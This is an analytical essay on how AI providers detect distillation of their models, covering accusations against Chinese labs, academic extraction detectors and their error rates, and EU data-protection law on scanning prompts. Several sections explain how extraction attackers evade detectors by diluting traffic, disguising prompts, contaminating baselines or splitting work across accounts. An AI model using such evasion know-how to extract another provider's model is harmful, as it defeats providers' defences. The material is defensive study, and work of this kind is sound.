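Google did not name the operator. It attributed attempts of this kind to companies and researchers around the world, without singling out any country. Mahmood (2026) nonetheless cited this report in written testimony to the House committee to support a statement that Google and other American companies had accused Chinese companies.

Google's response suggests that a provider can sometimes protect its model without finding out who is behind an account. Its systems had to examine the prompts, but hiding a reasoning trace does not require knowing the user's name or employer. A mistake also harms the user less. Someone who innocently asked for reasoning in Portuguese would get a summary, whereas wrongly linking an account to a laboratory could lead to a ban.

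### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in attributing each of the three February campaigns to a company. It did not define the term or publish a false positive rate, raw data or a count of mistaken suspensions. It released a description of its findings and one prompt that approximates those it saw, although it wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. Even if only 2% of the 24,000 accounts were uninvolved, Anthropic would have wrongly accused 480 customers.

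Some support comes from outside the providers' logs. Users noticed in January 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This suggests that Kimi learned from Claude's answers, but a model can also pick those up from public web pages and shared datasets. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused all three companies, as well as Alibaba and two others, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*.

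No court had examined the February evidence when Anthropic published it. The next day, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had not announced lawsuits against the three companies. In a lawsuit, the defendants could have challenged the links between accounts and demanded the logs behind them.

China's government rejects the accusations. In July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce replied that such claims "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard (CSET translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, 2026). The ministry added, without giving evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run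 Global Times that the Alibaba accusation was meant to hold back China's technology (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). The ministry is right that the public evidence is thin, but neither the ministry nor Tian offers another explanation for the traffic.

Other critics, such as Sokhansanj, doubt that the volumes matter, especially DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. At Lambert's rate, those exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, well below the 6.4 billion in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data. That is enough data to be useful, but it does little to support Anthropic's broader claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

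Many people found the complaint hypocritical. Elon Musk, whose company has distilled OpenAI's models, wrote, "How dare they steal what Anthropic stole from human programmers", as quoted in Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and that it also faced a case over scraping Reddit. This record weakens Anthropic's moral position but doesn't affect whether it linked the accounts correctly. Anthropic's interests are a better reason for caution, because it used the disclosure to argue for export controls, and by June it was preparing to sell shares to the public while investors asked how well it could protect its models from imitation.

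Providers can reasonably withhold detection thresholds and technical details, because a distiller who knows which signals a provider uses can vary the templates, pay with separate cards and stagger the requests. Google accordingly offers only "a broad view" of the activity it detects. But this is a poor reason to withhold error rates. A provider could report how many suspended accounts it later restored, or let an outside auditor check a random sample of its links, without telling distillers how to avoid detection.

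## Detecting extraction from prompt statistics: a 2026 experiment

Anthropic has not published its detectors' error rates, but academic researchers have published theirs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, by Shuze Liu, Qianwen Guo and Yushun Dong of Florida State University, describes a detector that uses only the text of prompts, not the model's answers or request metadata. In tests, it flagged 0.3% of innocent traffic windows and every window that came entirely from an attacker. A provider might be able to find distillers this way without tracing payment cards and IP addresses, but that depends on how low the error rate stays on a real service and how many prompts each account sends.

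### Comparing a window with innocent traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong test whether the prompts in a window, taken together, differ from prompts that the provider already believes to be innocent.

First, a small language model called a sentence encoder converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The detector measures the similarity of two vectors x and y with a kernel function:

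k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ controls how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues take σ from the median distance between innocent prompts and average the kernel over half, one, two and four times that value.

The detector then compares a batch X of innocent prompts with the window Y by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

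MMD²(X, Y) = mean of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 × mean of k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first mean covers all pairs of different prompts within the innocent batch, the second covers all such pairs within the window, and the third covers all pairs with one prompt from each. The result is large when prompts resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. If all three means are 0.5, the result is 0. If the window's prompts are more alike (0.7) and have less in common with the innocent ones (0.4), the result is 0.5 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

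To set the threshold, the researchers compare 1,000 pairs of innocent batches and take the 95th percentile of the results. This requires no examples of attacks, which a provider may not have. For each new window, the detector averages the MMD² against 20 innocent batches and flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

A 95th-percentile threshold would normally produce a 5% false positive rate. The rate is lower here because the threshold was set from 1,000 single comparisons, and a single comparison varies much more by chance than an average of 20 does. The false positive rate was 5.3% when Liu's group used one comparison per window and 0.3% when they used five.

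### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack prompts and innocent prompts. The attack prompts came from four published extraction methods. One generates medical questions, one puts reading-comprehension questions into a template, and two build prompts from Wikipedia text. The innocent prompts were mostly inputs that the attacked model was meant to handle, such as film reviews, news articles and factual questions.

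Each window contained 1,500 prompts. For every pair, the researchers tested 50 innocent windows, 50 attack windows and 50 windows of each mixture, and repeated this with three random seeds. They also adapted six older methods to use the same vectors and set their thresholds from innocent traffic alone.

| Detector | What it measures | Innocent windows flagged | Caught at 5% attack share | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
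|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between two batches | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the centre of innocent traffic, relative to its usual spread | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Pseudo-class energy | Fit with clusters of innocent prompts | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| DATE | Unusual wording | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | Share of closely similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
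| CAP | Range of subjects covered | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between neighbouring prompts | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Only Mahalanobis distance caught more attacks than MMD at a 5% attack share, but it also flagged 47 times as many attack-free windows. The other five methods caught fewer attacks than MMD at both low shares, despite raising many more false alarms.

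Detection rates varied widely between the pairs. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window when the attacker sent templated reading questions. It caught only 4% of windows when the attacker sent ordinary Wikipedia sentences and the innocent users asked questions from either of two factual-question datasets. In those two pairs, the attacker's prompts were closest in meaning to everyone else's.

### PRADA and the move from images to text

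The best-known of the older detectors is PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues designed for image classifiers (*PRADA*, 2018). Attackers at the time often started with a few real images and altered them step by step. PRADA measures the distances between a user's successive queries and uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The distances roughly follow one for innocent users, but not for an attacker who mixes real images with altered ones.

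The method depends heavily on that style of attack. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting attackers who send ordinary images from another dataset. Juuti's group had found that an attacker could escape detection by adding dummy queries, though this took three to ten times more queries.

PRADA originally detected every attack its developers tried, with no false positives. When Liu and colleagues applied its original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of innocent users' streams and 49.0% of attackers', about the same as random guessing. SEAT had a false positive rate below 0.05% on images, but on text it flagged 14.3% of innocent accounts and only 15.0% of attackers'. A detector's low error rate on one kind of traffic is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform on another, and this applies to MMD too.

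### Weaknesses of the MMD detector

Diluted attacks are very hard to detect in small windows. At a 10% attack share, MMD detected 93.6% of 1,500-prompt windows but only 4.8% of 100-prompt windows on five representative pairs.

If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker and the rest is typical innocent traffic, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic. A 10% share therefore gives a hundredth of the full value, and a 5% share gives a four-hundredth. Random differences between innocent batches are roughly inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so halving the attacker's share means the window must be about four times as large for the same reliability.

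The detector also needs reference traffic that contains no attack prompts. Liu's group mixed attack prompts into the reference pool and recalibrated the detector. With 1% contamination, detection at a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of innocent windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because its baseline for normal traffic now included 5% attack prompts. A distiller who was active before the provider began monitoring could cause this contamination without intending to.

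An attacker can also choose prompts that look more like innocent traffic. In a test on film reviews, two versions of this strategy reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% and 78%. Detection stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more, and the disguise lowered the student's accuracy from about 76% to 67%. The test covered only one task and two versions of the strategy, and the researchers expect stronger attackers to do better.

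The most serious weakness is the innocent traffic. Only one of the 14 pairs used chatbot conversations, and those were limited to medical topics. In the other 13, the innocent users all did one task from a public dataset, and the researchers drew every window at random from the same pool. Real traffic changes from week to week, and unrelated customers can suddenly ask about the same things.

### How many flags are correct

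Even if the 0.3% rate held on a real service, most flags could be wrong. Suppose a provider checks 1,000,000 windows, of which 1,000 consist entirely of attack traffic. The detector flags all 1,000, along with 0.3% of the 999,000 innocent windows, or about 2,997. About one flag in four is correct. If there are only 100 attack windows, the number of false alarms hardly changes, and about one flag in 31 is correct.

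Each window contains 1,500 prompts, so the 2,997 false alarms cover about 4.5 million prompts, which employees might read to check the flags.

The result is also very sensitive to the false positive rate, which is estimated from about six flagged windows out of 2,100. If the true rate were 0.6%, only one in seven flags in the first example would be correct.

A provider could wait for two flags in a row before acting. If errors were independent, this would cut the 2,997 false alarms to about nine. But a customer whose work is unusual this week will probably do similar work next week, and so would often be wrongly flagged again.

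### A test on real conversations

Real traffic produced a much higher error rate. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran a version of the MMD test with innocent traffic drawn from about a million prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, counting each scrambled IP address as one account. Khilar hid 50 attacking accounts among each week's users. Each attacking account sent about as many prompts as a typical user, and together they sent around 1,640 a week.

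Khilar set the threshold from the previous eight weeks, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The test caught 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics problems and 32% of those that used generated coding tasks, but only 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions. With this false positive rate, the provider in the earlier example would wrongly flag almost 116,000 windows. Even if the test caught every attack, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

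The two experiments used different encoders, kernels and windows, so real traffic may not account for the whole difference. But Khilar explains convincingly why real traffic should matter. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. To stand out, a campaign has to look more coordinated than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week. Windows drawn at random from a fixed pool contain no deadlines or company scripts, so a threshold based on them will be too low.

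Khilar also warns against counting windows as if they were independent. One detector in the study raised no false alarms in 960 windows, which would normally suggest a rate below about 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share events. If 12% of weeks contained an event that set off the detector, there would still be almost a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 weeks. The data therefore only show that the rate is probably below about 12%.

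### Accounts that are too small to test

Anthropic's totals in the February disclosure work out to about 667 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), so an average account would have filled less than half of a 1,500-prompt window during the whole campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full text of its September threat report, gives figures for later campaigns that vary much more.

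| Campaign | Accounts | Average exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | About 24,000 | About 667 in total |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | About 850 a day |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), ten days in June | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | About 56 |

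An average account in the Alibaba campaign would have filled a window in two days at the campaign's peak, while the accounts in Moonshot's network would have taken most of a year.

A provider could use smaller windows, since 100 prompts were enough to catch nearly all pure attack traffic on the five representative pairs in Liu's experiment. But the innocent windows there were random samples of everybody's prompts, so a test against the provider's general traffic could flag a customer who specialises in one subject as readily as it flags a distiller. A threshold high enough to tolerate such specialists will miss a distiller who sends little from each account. Diao and colleagues make the same objection to PRADA and other detectors that examine one account at a time. In Khilar's main comparison, the per-account tests caught at most 1% of campaigns.

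A provider could instead pool the prompts of many accounts. If it pools them at random, the distiller's share may be tiny. Khilar notes that 50 attacking accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000. By the ρ² rule, a share that small would require windows 10,000 times as large as a 5% share does, or about 15 million prompts, and ordinary changes in what people ask would probably hide the signal. The provider therefore has to pool accounts it already suspects are connected, and grouping them by payment card or server is a form of account linking.

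### Finding groups from prompts alone

Khilar built a detector that looks for such groups without using metadata. It first describes how the subjects of each account's prompts differ from the previous four weeks' traffic, in the form of a vector y. It then removes the change that all accounts share that week and compares every pair of accounts a and b by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

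similarity(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (‖yₐ‖ ‖y_b‖)

This depends only on the direction in which an account differs from normal traffic, not on the size of the difference. A user who asks only about chemistry has a large vector, but it doesn't affect the result unless other accounts' vectors point the same way. If half the prompts from each of fifty accounts are about the same kind of mathematics, their vectors point the same way even if the other prompts are ordinary. The detector selects the group with the strongest common direction and compares its score with scores from past weeks.

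Khilar fixed the design and then tested it once on 17 later weeks. It detected every campaign that used mathematics problems, and 50% to 96% of those in which half the prompts were ordinary. Its false positive rate was 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the encoder and the users included, compared with a target of 1%.

These results depended on attackers being a large share of accounts, 14% to 50% in the smaller groups tested. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and properly calibrated. A campaign that grew slowly during the calibration period also cut this detector's success rate from 98% to 32%.

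The detector flags coordinated interest in an unusual subject, whatever the purpose. When Khilar simulated ten innocent accounts running a standard mathematics benchmark, the detector flagged them every time. A company comparing models before buying one would behave much like those accounts.

Some campaigns may be impossible to detect from prompts. Suppose innocent users who behave exactly like the distiller's accounts appear in a fraction π of weeks. A test that catches the distiller with probability p must flag these users with the same probability, so its false positive rate is at least πp. If the provider accepts a false positive rate of at most α, p can be at most α/π. With α = 1% and π = 10%, no test can catch the distiller more than 10% of the time.

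This matters most when a company forwards its own customers' requests to someone else's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, because the prompts then come from real users. Khilar did not simulate such traffic. A detector might still flag an account that carried many people's conversations or only the most valuable ones.

Disguising a campaign reduces what a student model gains when distillers must write their own prompts, but the size of the reduction depends on the student. Khilar trained a small model that could solve only 3.5% of the school mathematics problems it was tested on. It gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 easily detected prompts, but at most 4.4 points from a campaign that escaped every detector. A different model, which already had most of the skill and mainly needed to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts, and mixing in ordinary prompts did not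 measurably reduce its gain. A laboratory with a strong base model may be closer to the second case for many skills.

### Scoring one session at a time

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes another detector, which gives each prompt a suspicion score without needing large windows or groups of accounts. The score is based on the prompt's length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. If the score exceeds 0.6, the system adds to the answer a sentence that mentions an obscure topic, in the hope that the distiller's software will waste queries on it. In tests on medicine, finance and law, this reduced the student's agreement with the teacher by 6.2% on average.

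The score is crude. Every prompt starts at 0.20, gains 0.15 for having at least eight tokens and up to another 0.15 for its keywords, and gains up to 0.35 as the session continues. The last increase depends on the distiller's total query budget, which a provider would not know. With a budget of 1,000, a request for an explanation, written as a sentence of ordinary length, would cross the threshold at about the 143rd prompt of a session, and a student revising for an exam could send that many. Dai and Dong used individual benchmark questions to represent innocent users, so their experiment provides little evidence about long sessions.

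A mistake would do limited harm, because the system does not block anyone and the user would only see an irrelevant suggestion. But the method follows individual sessions closely, and a distiller can delay detection by splitting the work across several sessions.

### From a flagged window to an account

The provider can test a pooled window without knowing who sent the prompts. It could remove names and account numbers before computing the vectors, and the MMD would not change. The vectors still represent what people wrote, but no employee needs to read the text at this stage.

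Acting on a flag does require identities. The detector scores the window as a whole, not individual prompts. If 10% of a 1,500-prompt window comes from a distiller, the flag is correct, but 1,350 of the prompts belong to other people. To suspend the right accounts, the provider has to work out which prompts raised the score and who sent them, so it must have kept a link between prompts and accounts for everyone in the window. Storing that link separately and allowing access only after a flag would reduce the intrusion but would not make the data anonymous.

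Khilar's group detector gives reviewers a shorter list, but it has to track accounts from the start. An earlier version flagged groups made up almost entirely of attacking accounts, but those groups included only 12% to 31% of the campaign. Text analysis worked better when combined with metadata. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if the provider had already linked them, prompt similarity identified nearly all the rest. That test assumed the provider knew the size of the campaign, and it used thresholds a real provider could not have set in advance.

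A provider might try to confirm its suspicion by slowing down the flagged accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test exposed every campaign that redirected its work to unflagged accounts. It also implicated innocent teams that shared a task queue in 82% to 98% of runs, and the full test took 12 weeks. At the error rates measured in larger populations, the provider would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each detection.

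Liu and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, restricting access to it, limiting how long the provider keeps it, and giving affected users human review and a way to appeal. Retention limits only partly conflict with calibration. Khilar's method needs about four weeks of recent traffic for comparison, but only the scores from earlier weeks, so a provider could delete the older prompts. The records that connect prompts to accounts are harder to give up, because without them the provider can detect a campaign but cannot stop it.

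## European law on security logs: the Breyer judgment

Most of the records a provider keeps to link prompts to accounts concern people it has no reason to suspect. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, challenged a simpler version of this practice by suing the Federal Republic of Germany, whose websites logged every visit in case a visitor turned out to be an attacker. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016).

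### What the websites recorded

Most of the federal government's public websites kept a log of the page each visitor requested, any terms typed into search fields, the time, the amount of data transferred, whether the request succeeded, and the visitor's IP address. The government kept these logs to prevent attacks and make it possible to prosecute attackers. It was particularly concerned about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests until it stops working.

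Breyer asked the German courts to stop the government from storing his IP address after a visit ended, unless it needed the address to restore the service after a fault. An appeal court in Berlin agreed with him only for visits during which he had revealed his identity, for example by entering an email address with his name in it. Both sides appealed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, referred two questions to the CJEU.

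Both questions arose from the IP addresses. The CJEU mentioned the search terms when it described the logs but did not discuss them separately, although they are the part of the logs most similar to prompts. The judgment is therefore much better guidance on request metadata than on the text of conversations.

### When an IP address is personal data

Breyer's internet provider gave him a dynamic IP address, which changed with each new connection. The website could not tell from the address who he was, but the internet provider could. German lawyers disagreed about whether that made the address personal data for the website. Some held that data are personal if anyone can identify the person, while others held that it depends on whether the holder can do so without disproportionate effort.

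The CJEU asked which means of identification someone was reasonably likely to use. It excluded means that the law prohibits or that would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law did not let internet providers give a customer's name directly to a website. But after a cyberattack, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain the name and prosecute. The CJEU concluded that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has such legal means.

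This reasoning matters mainly for people who use a chatbot without an account, because most of an AI provider's customers have given it an email address or a payment card. A provider probably could not avoid it by arguing that distillation is primarily a breach of contract, not a crime, and so gives it no comparable legal means of identifying these users. The provider could use the same logs to report a real attack, and the judgment applied to Breyer even though nobody had accused him of attacking a website.

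European data protection law protects people, not companies, so facts about a laboratory's corporate account are not personal data by themselves, though the name of the employee who opened it is.

### Removing names, and the plan to change the definition

A provider might hope to avoid these rules through pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and account numbers with codes. The CJEU considered this in EDPS v SRB (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers beforehand that Deloitte might receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected.

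The CJEU held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still match them to their writers. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking. As Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains, the CJEU also held that the comments related to their writers because they expressed personal opinions, and that the SRB's duty to name recipients depended on its own position when it collected the data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

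A provider therefore still holds personal data if it removes account numbers before running a statistical test but keeps the list that connects prompts to accounts. An outside auditor without the list might not hold personal data. However, prompts often contain names, employers or passages from a CV, so the auditor may still be able to identify people without the account numbers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under its proposed change to the GDPR, data would not have counted as personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing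 definition of personal data and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its position. *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the package as a proposal on 17 November. Even the Commission's version would have done little to help a provider that holds both the prompts and the account records.

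### Security weighed against privacy

The second question in Breyer concerned a German statute that let website operators use visitors' data without consent only to provide the service and charge for it. Most German legal writers read it as requiring operators to delete all other data when a visit ended, even if they wanted it for security.

The CJEU held that a member state could not categorically rule out such storage. EU law allowed processing necessary for a legitimate interest unless the person's rights outweighed that interest, and a national statute could not decide that balance in advance for a whole category of data. Operators might have a legitimate interest in keeping their websites working beyond each individual visit.

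The CJEU required German courts to weigh the competing interests but did not weigh them itself. Zuvela (2017) therefore went too far in reporting, in *Cybersecurity interests allow for IP retention court rules*, that the CJEU had found the storage of IP addresses compliant with EU law.

The Bundesgerichtshof (2017) could not weigh them either, because the Berlin court had not established enough facts. The government admitted that it stored no IP addresses on many of its websites because they were not under enough pressure from attacks. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to Berlin with instructions to establish how great the danger was to the other websites, and to take deterrence and criminal prosecution into account. Breyer said he was glad that the court was questioning "unfounded and across-the-board logging".

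By this reasoning, an operator needs evidence of a threat to the specific service it monitors. Anthropic described reseller networks that spread traffic across its API and cloud platforms. That is a reason to examine traffic there, but a provider would need separate evidence to justify searching conversations in a consumer app.

### The legitimate-interest test

Breyer was decided under a 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced in 2018. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR keeps almost the same rule, though public authorities can no longer use it for their official tasks. A company that relies on it must meet three conditions:

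1. It pursues a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned do not override it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied the legitimate interest test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. A privacy notice that mentions only "security" would poorly describe a search for commercial imitators.

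To meet the second condition, the processing must serve its purpose, and no less intrusive method may be available. A detector that rarely finds distillers could fail for that reason alone. It is less clear how well an alternative has to work. The EDPB refers, in substance, to alternatives that would be "just as effective", but it also quotes an adviser to the CJEU who thought adequate performance was enough. Suppose that payment data and IP addresses reveal 70% of campaigns, and adding the text of prompts reveals 90%. Text analysis could pass if an alternative must be just as effective, but under the adviser's approach a regulator could decide that 70% is adequate and the analysis is unnecessary.

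For the third condition, the EDPB considers how revealing the data are, how many people the processing affects, what may happen to them, and whether they could reasonably expect the processing. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation. The EDPB also warns that large-scale, indiscriminate data collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves. This warning was about collecting training data from the web, but people who know that a company may read their prompts could react in the same way.

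A purely commercial interest can qualify as a legitimate interest. The Dutch data protection authority fined the Dutch tennis federation, KNLTB, €525,000 for passing its members' contact details to a sports shop and a lottery company for payment. The authority argued that only interests recognised in law could be legitimate. The CJEU disagreed in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024). According to Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024), the court held that an interest need not appear in legislation. It must still be lawful, and the processing must be strictly necessary.

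The CJEU suggested that the federation could have asked its members for permission first, which would have been less intrusive. A provider cannot use that alternative against distillers, because they would refuse. The judgment is also relevant in Britain because the UK GDPR contains the same provision (Ogilvie-Harris, 2024, *The Court of Justice of the European Union decides that “commercial interests*).

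### Is imitation a security threat?

The GDPR's recitals, which explain its provisions but are not binding, recognise two interests that providers might invoke. Recital 47 covers processing strictly necessary to prevent fraud. Recital 49 covers network and information security, meaning a system's ability to resist events and actions that compromise its data or the services that depend on it. Its examples include unauthorised access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks.

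Distillation fits these descriptions only in part, depending on how the distiller gets the answers.

| What the distiller does | Closest interest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen API key | Network security | Someone gains access without permission |
| Pays with a stolen card or opens accounts under false names | Fraud prevention | The distiller deceives the provider about payment or identity |
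| Tricks the model into revealing hidden reasoning | Unclear | This defeats a protective measure, but the service keeps working and no user's data leak |
| Collects ordinary answers under its own name, against the terms | Commercial | The service works as intended, and the harm comes from competition |

The EDPB's examples of possible legitimate interests include "improving threat detection in an information system" and developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour. The EDPB does not mention distillation in either example, and both interests must still meet the other two conditions. A customer who buys answers and trains a competing model on them does not threaten an information system in the usual sense.

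The provider can meet the first condition without describing its interest as security, since KNLTB allows commercial interests. The description matters more in the balancing, where protecting users from an attack should count for more than protecting revenue. Public safety can also add weight, but only when a campaign seeks dangerous capabilities.

Data processing for security must still meet the other conditions. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the CJEU accepted network security as a legitimate interest but told the German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside its social network for that purpose. The CJEU also doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing.

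No known ruling by an EU court or data protection authority settles whether detecting distillation counts as network security, or whether a provider may search all its users' prompts for signs of it. Providers therefore have to reason by analogy from cases about website logs and tennis players' addresses.

### From counting requests to naming a person

Counting requests is the easiest act to justify. The provider needs the totals for billing and to keep its servers running, and a count reveals little about what anyone wrote. The provider can also set limits using only a user's history from the current day or month. The justification is weaker if the provider combines the totals with IP addresses, payment details and working hours over many months, because this creates a profile of the customer.

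Embedding prompts, which turns them into vectors for statistical comparison, is more intrusive. The provider's computers already process the text to answer it, so embedding requires no new collection, but it uses the text for a new purpose and creates a new record. The vectors preserve much of a prompt's meaning, and researchers have reconstructed short texts from them, so they are not anonymous merely because people cannot read them.

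Whether embedding is necessary depends largely on evidence that few providers have published. Khilar's results on real conversations only weakly support screening everyone. A provider would have a stronger case if it measured the error rate on its own traffic, compared the results with those from metadata alone, and deleted vectors once they were too old to use as a baseline.

A provider needs a stronger reason to have employees read conversations. An employee who opens a flagged conversation may learn about a user's illness, divorce or unpublished invention, and perhaps recognise the user. The provider should have evidence beyond a single statistical flag, since most flags may be wrong. Reviewers could first see only the repeated parts of prompts, without names or account details, and open full conversations only if those parts still looked suspicious. This staged review also follows from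 data minimisation, the GDPR's requirement to use no more personal data than the purpose needs.

Naming an individual has the most serious consequences. A mistaken match could damage a researcher's career, especially if the provider passes it to a government. The provider often does not need the name, because it can close a fraudulent account without knowing who opened it. If an employee's identity is the only link to a laboratory, the provider could record that link and share the name only with the few people preparing a legal claim.

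The GDPR still applies to a match made using a public profile. If the provider records that someone committed fraud or a computer crime, Article 10, which restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, may also apply. These restrictions are a reason to keep an internal investigation separate from a public accusation. Anthropic, for example, did not publish any researchers' names.

### Sensitive information in prompts

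Article 9 of the GDPR may be the greatest obstacle to searching text. It prohibits processing data that reveal health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other sensitive facts unless one of the article's exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions.

In the Meta case, the CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data does not depend on whether a company intends to obtain it, so the prohibition could apply to a provider that is looking only for distillation. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. On a strict reading, a provider that embeds every prompt to detect distillation would need an exception for all of them, because some are certain to mention an illness or a political belief.

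The exceptions in Article 9 are a poor fit for this kind of screening. One covers data needed to establish or defend a legal claim, which could help once the provider has identified a suspected campaign but hardly covers screening millions of people beforehand. Another covers substantial public interest but requires a basis in EU or national law. Explicit consent raises the problems discussed below. A provider could try to filter out sensitive prompts before the analysis, but the filter would have to process them too. Courts have yet to decide how Article 9 applies here, and they might read it less strictly, since a strict reading would also make it hard to run a general chatbot.

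White reports that the member states' version of the Digital Omnibus would allow sensitive data to be used for biometric verification and AI training, with new safeguards. This would not obviously help with searching for distillers, which is neither of those uses, although training the detector might count as AI training.

### Notice, objection and retention

When a provider collects users' data, it must tell them why it will use the data and on which legal basis. If it relies on legitimate interest, it must also name the interest. It could say that it analyses prompts and account data to find customers who train competing models, without revealing its signals or thresholds. The EDPB suggests that companies also publish their balancing of interests, which would let users see why the provider thinks the analysis is justified.

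Users can object to processing based on a legitimate interest for reasons specific to their situation. For example, a lawyer could object that human review would expose clients' secrets. After an objection, the provider must stop the processing unless it has compelling reasons that override the user's, or needs the data for legal claims. The EDPB also mentions an unconditional opt-out as an extra safeguard for AI training, but this would be useless here because distillers would opt out.

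People named in someone else's prompts are harder to inform because the provider usually has no way to contact them. The GDPR excuses the provider from notifying people individually when that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB wants regulators to apply this exception strictly. The provider's best response is to avoid extracting names from prompts.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk, and large-scale text analysis would almost certainly need one. The provider would have to describe the search, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plan how to reduce the risks. The assessment should include false positive rates, since they determine how many innocent people may have their conversations read.

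Neither the GDPR nor Breyer sets a fixed retention period for security records, so a provider needs a reason for each period it chooses. The need for a baseline could justify keeping recent vectors, but it would not justify keeping the original prompts for years in case a new detector becomes available. Once the provider has a specific claim against an operator, it can keep the relevant evidence for longer and delete the rest.

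### Automated bans

Article 22 generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A permanent ban ends a contract and may cut a freelance programmer off from work in progress, so it is likely to have such effects in many cases, though perhaps not when someone loses a free account used occasionally for recipes.

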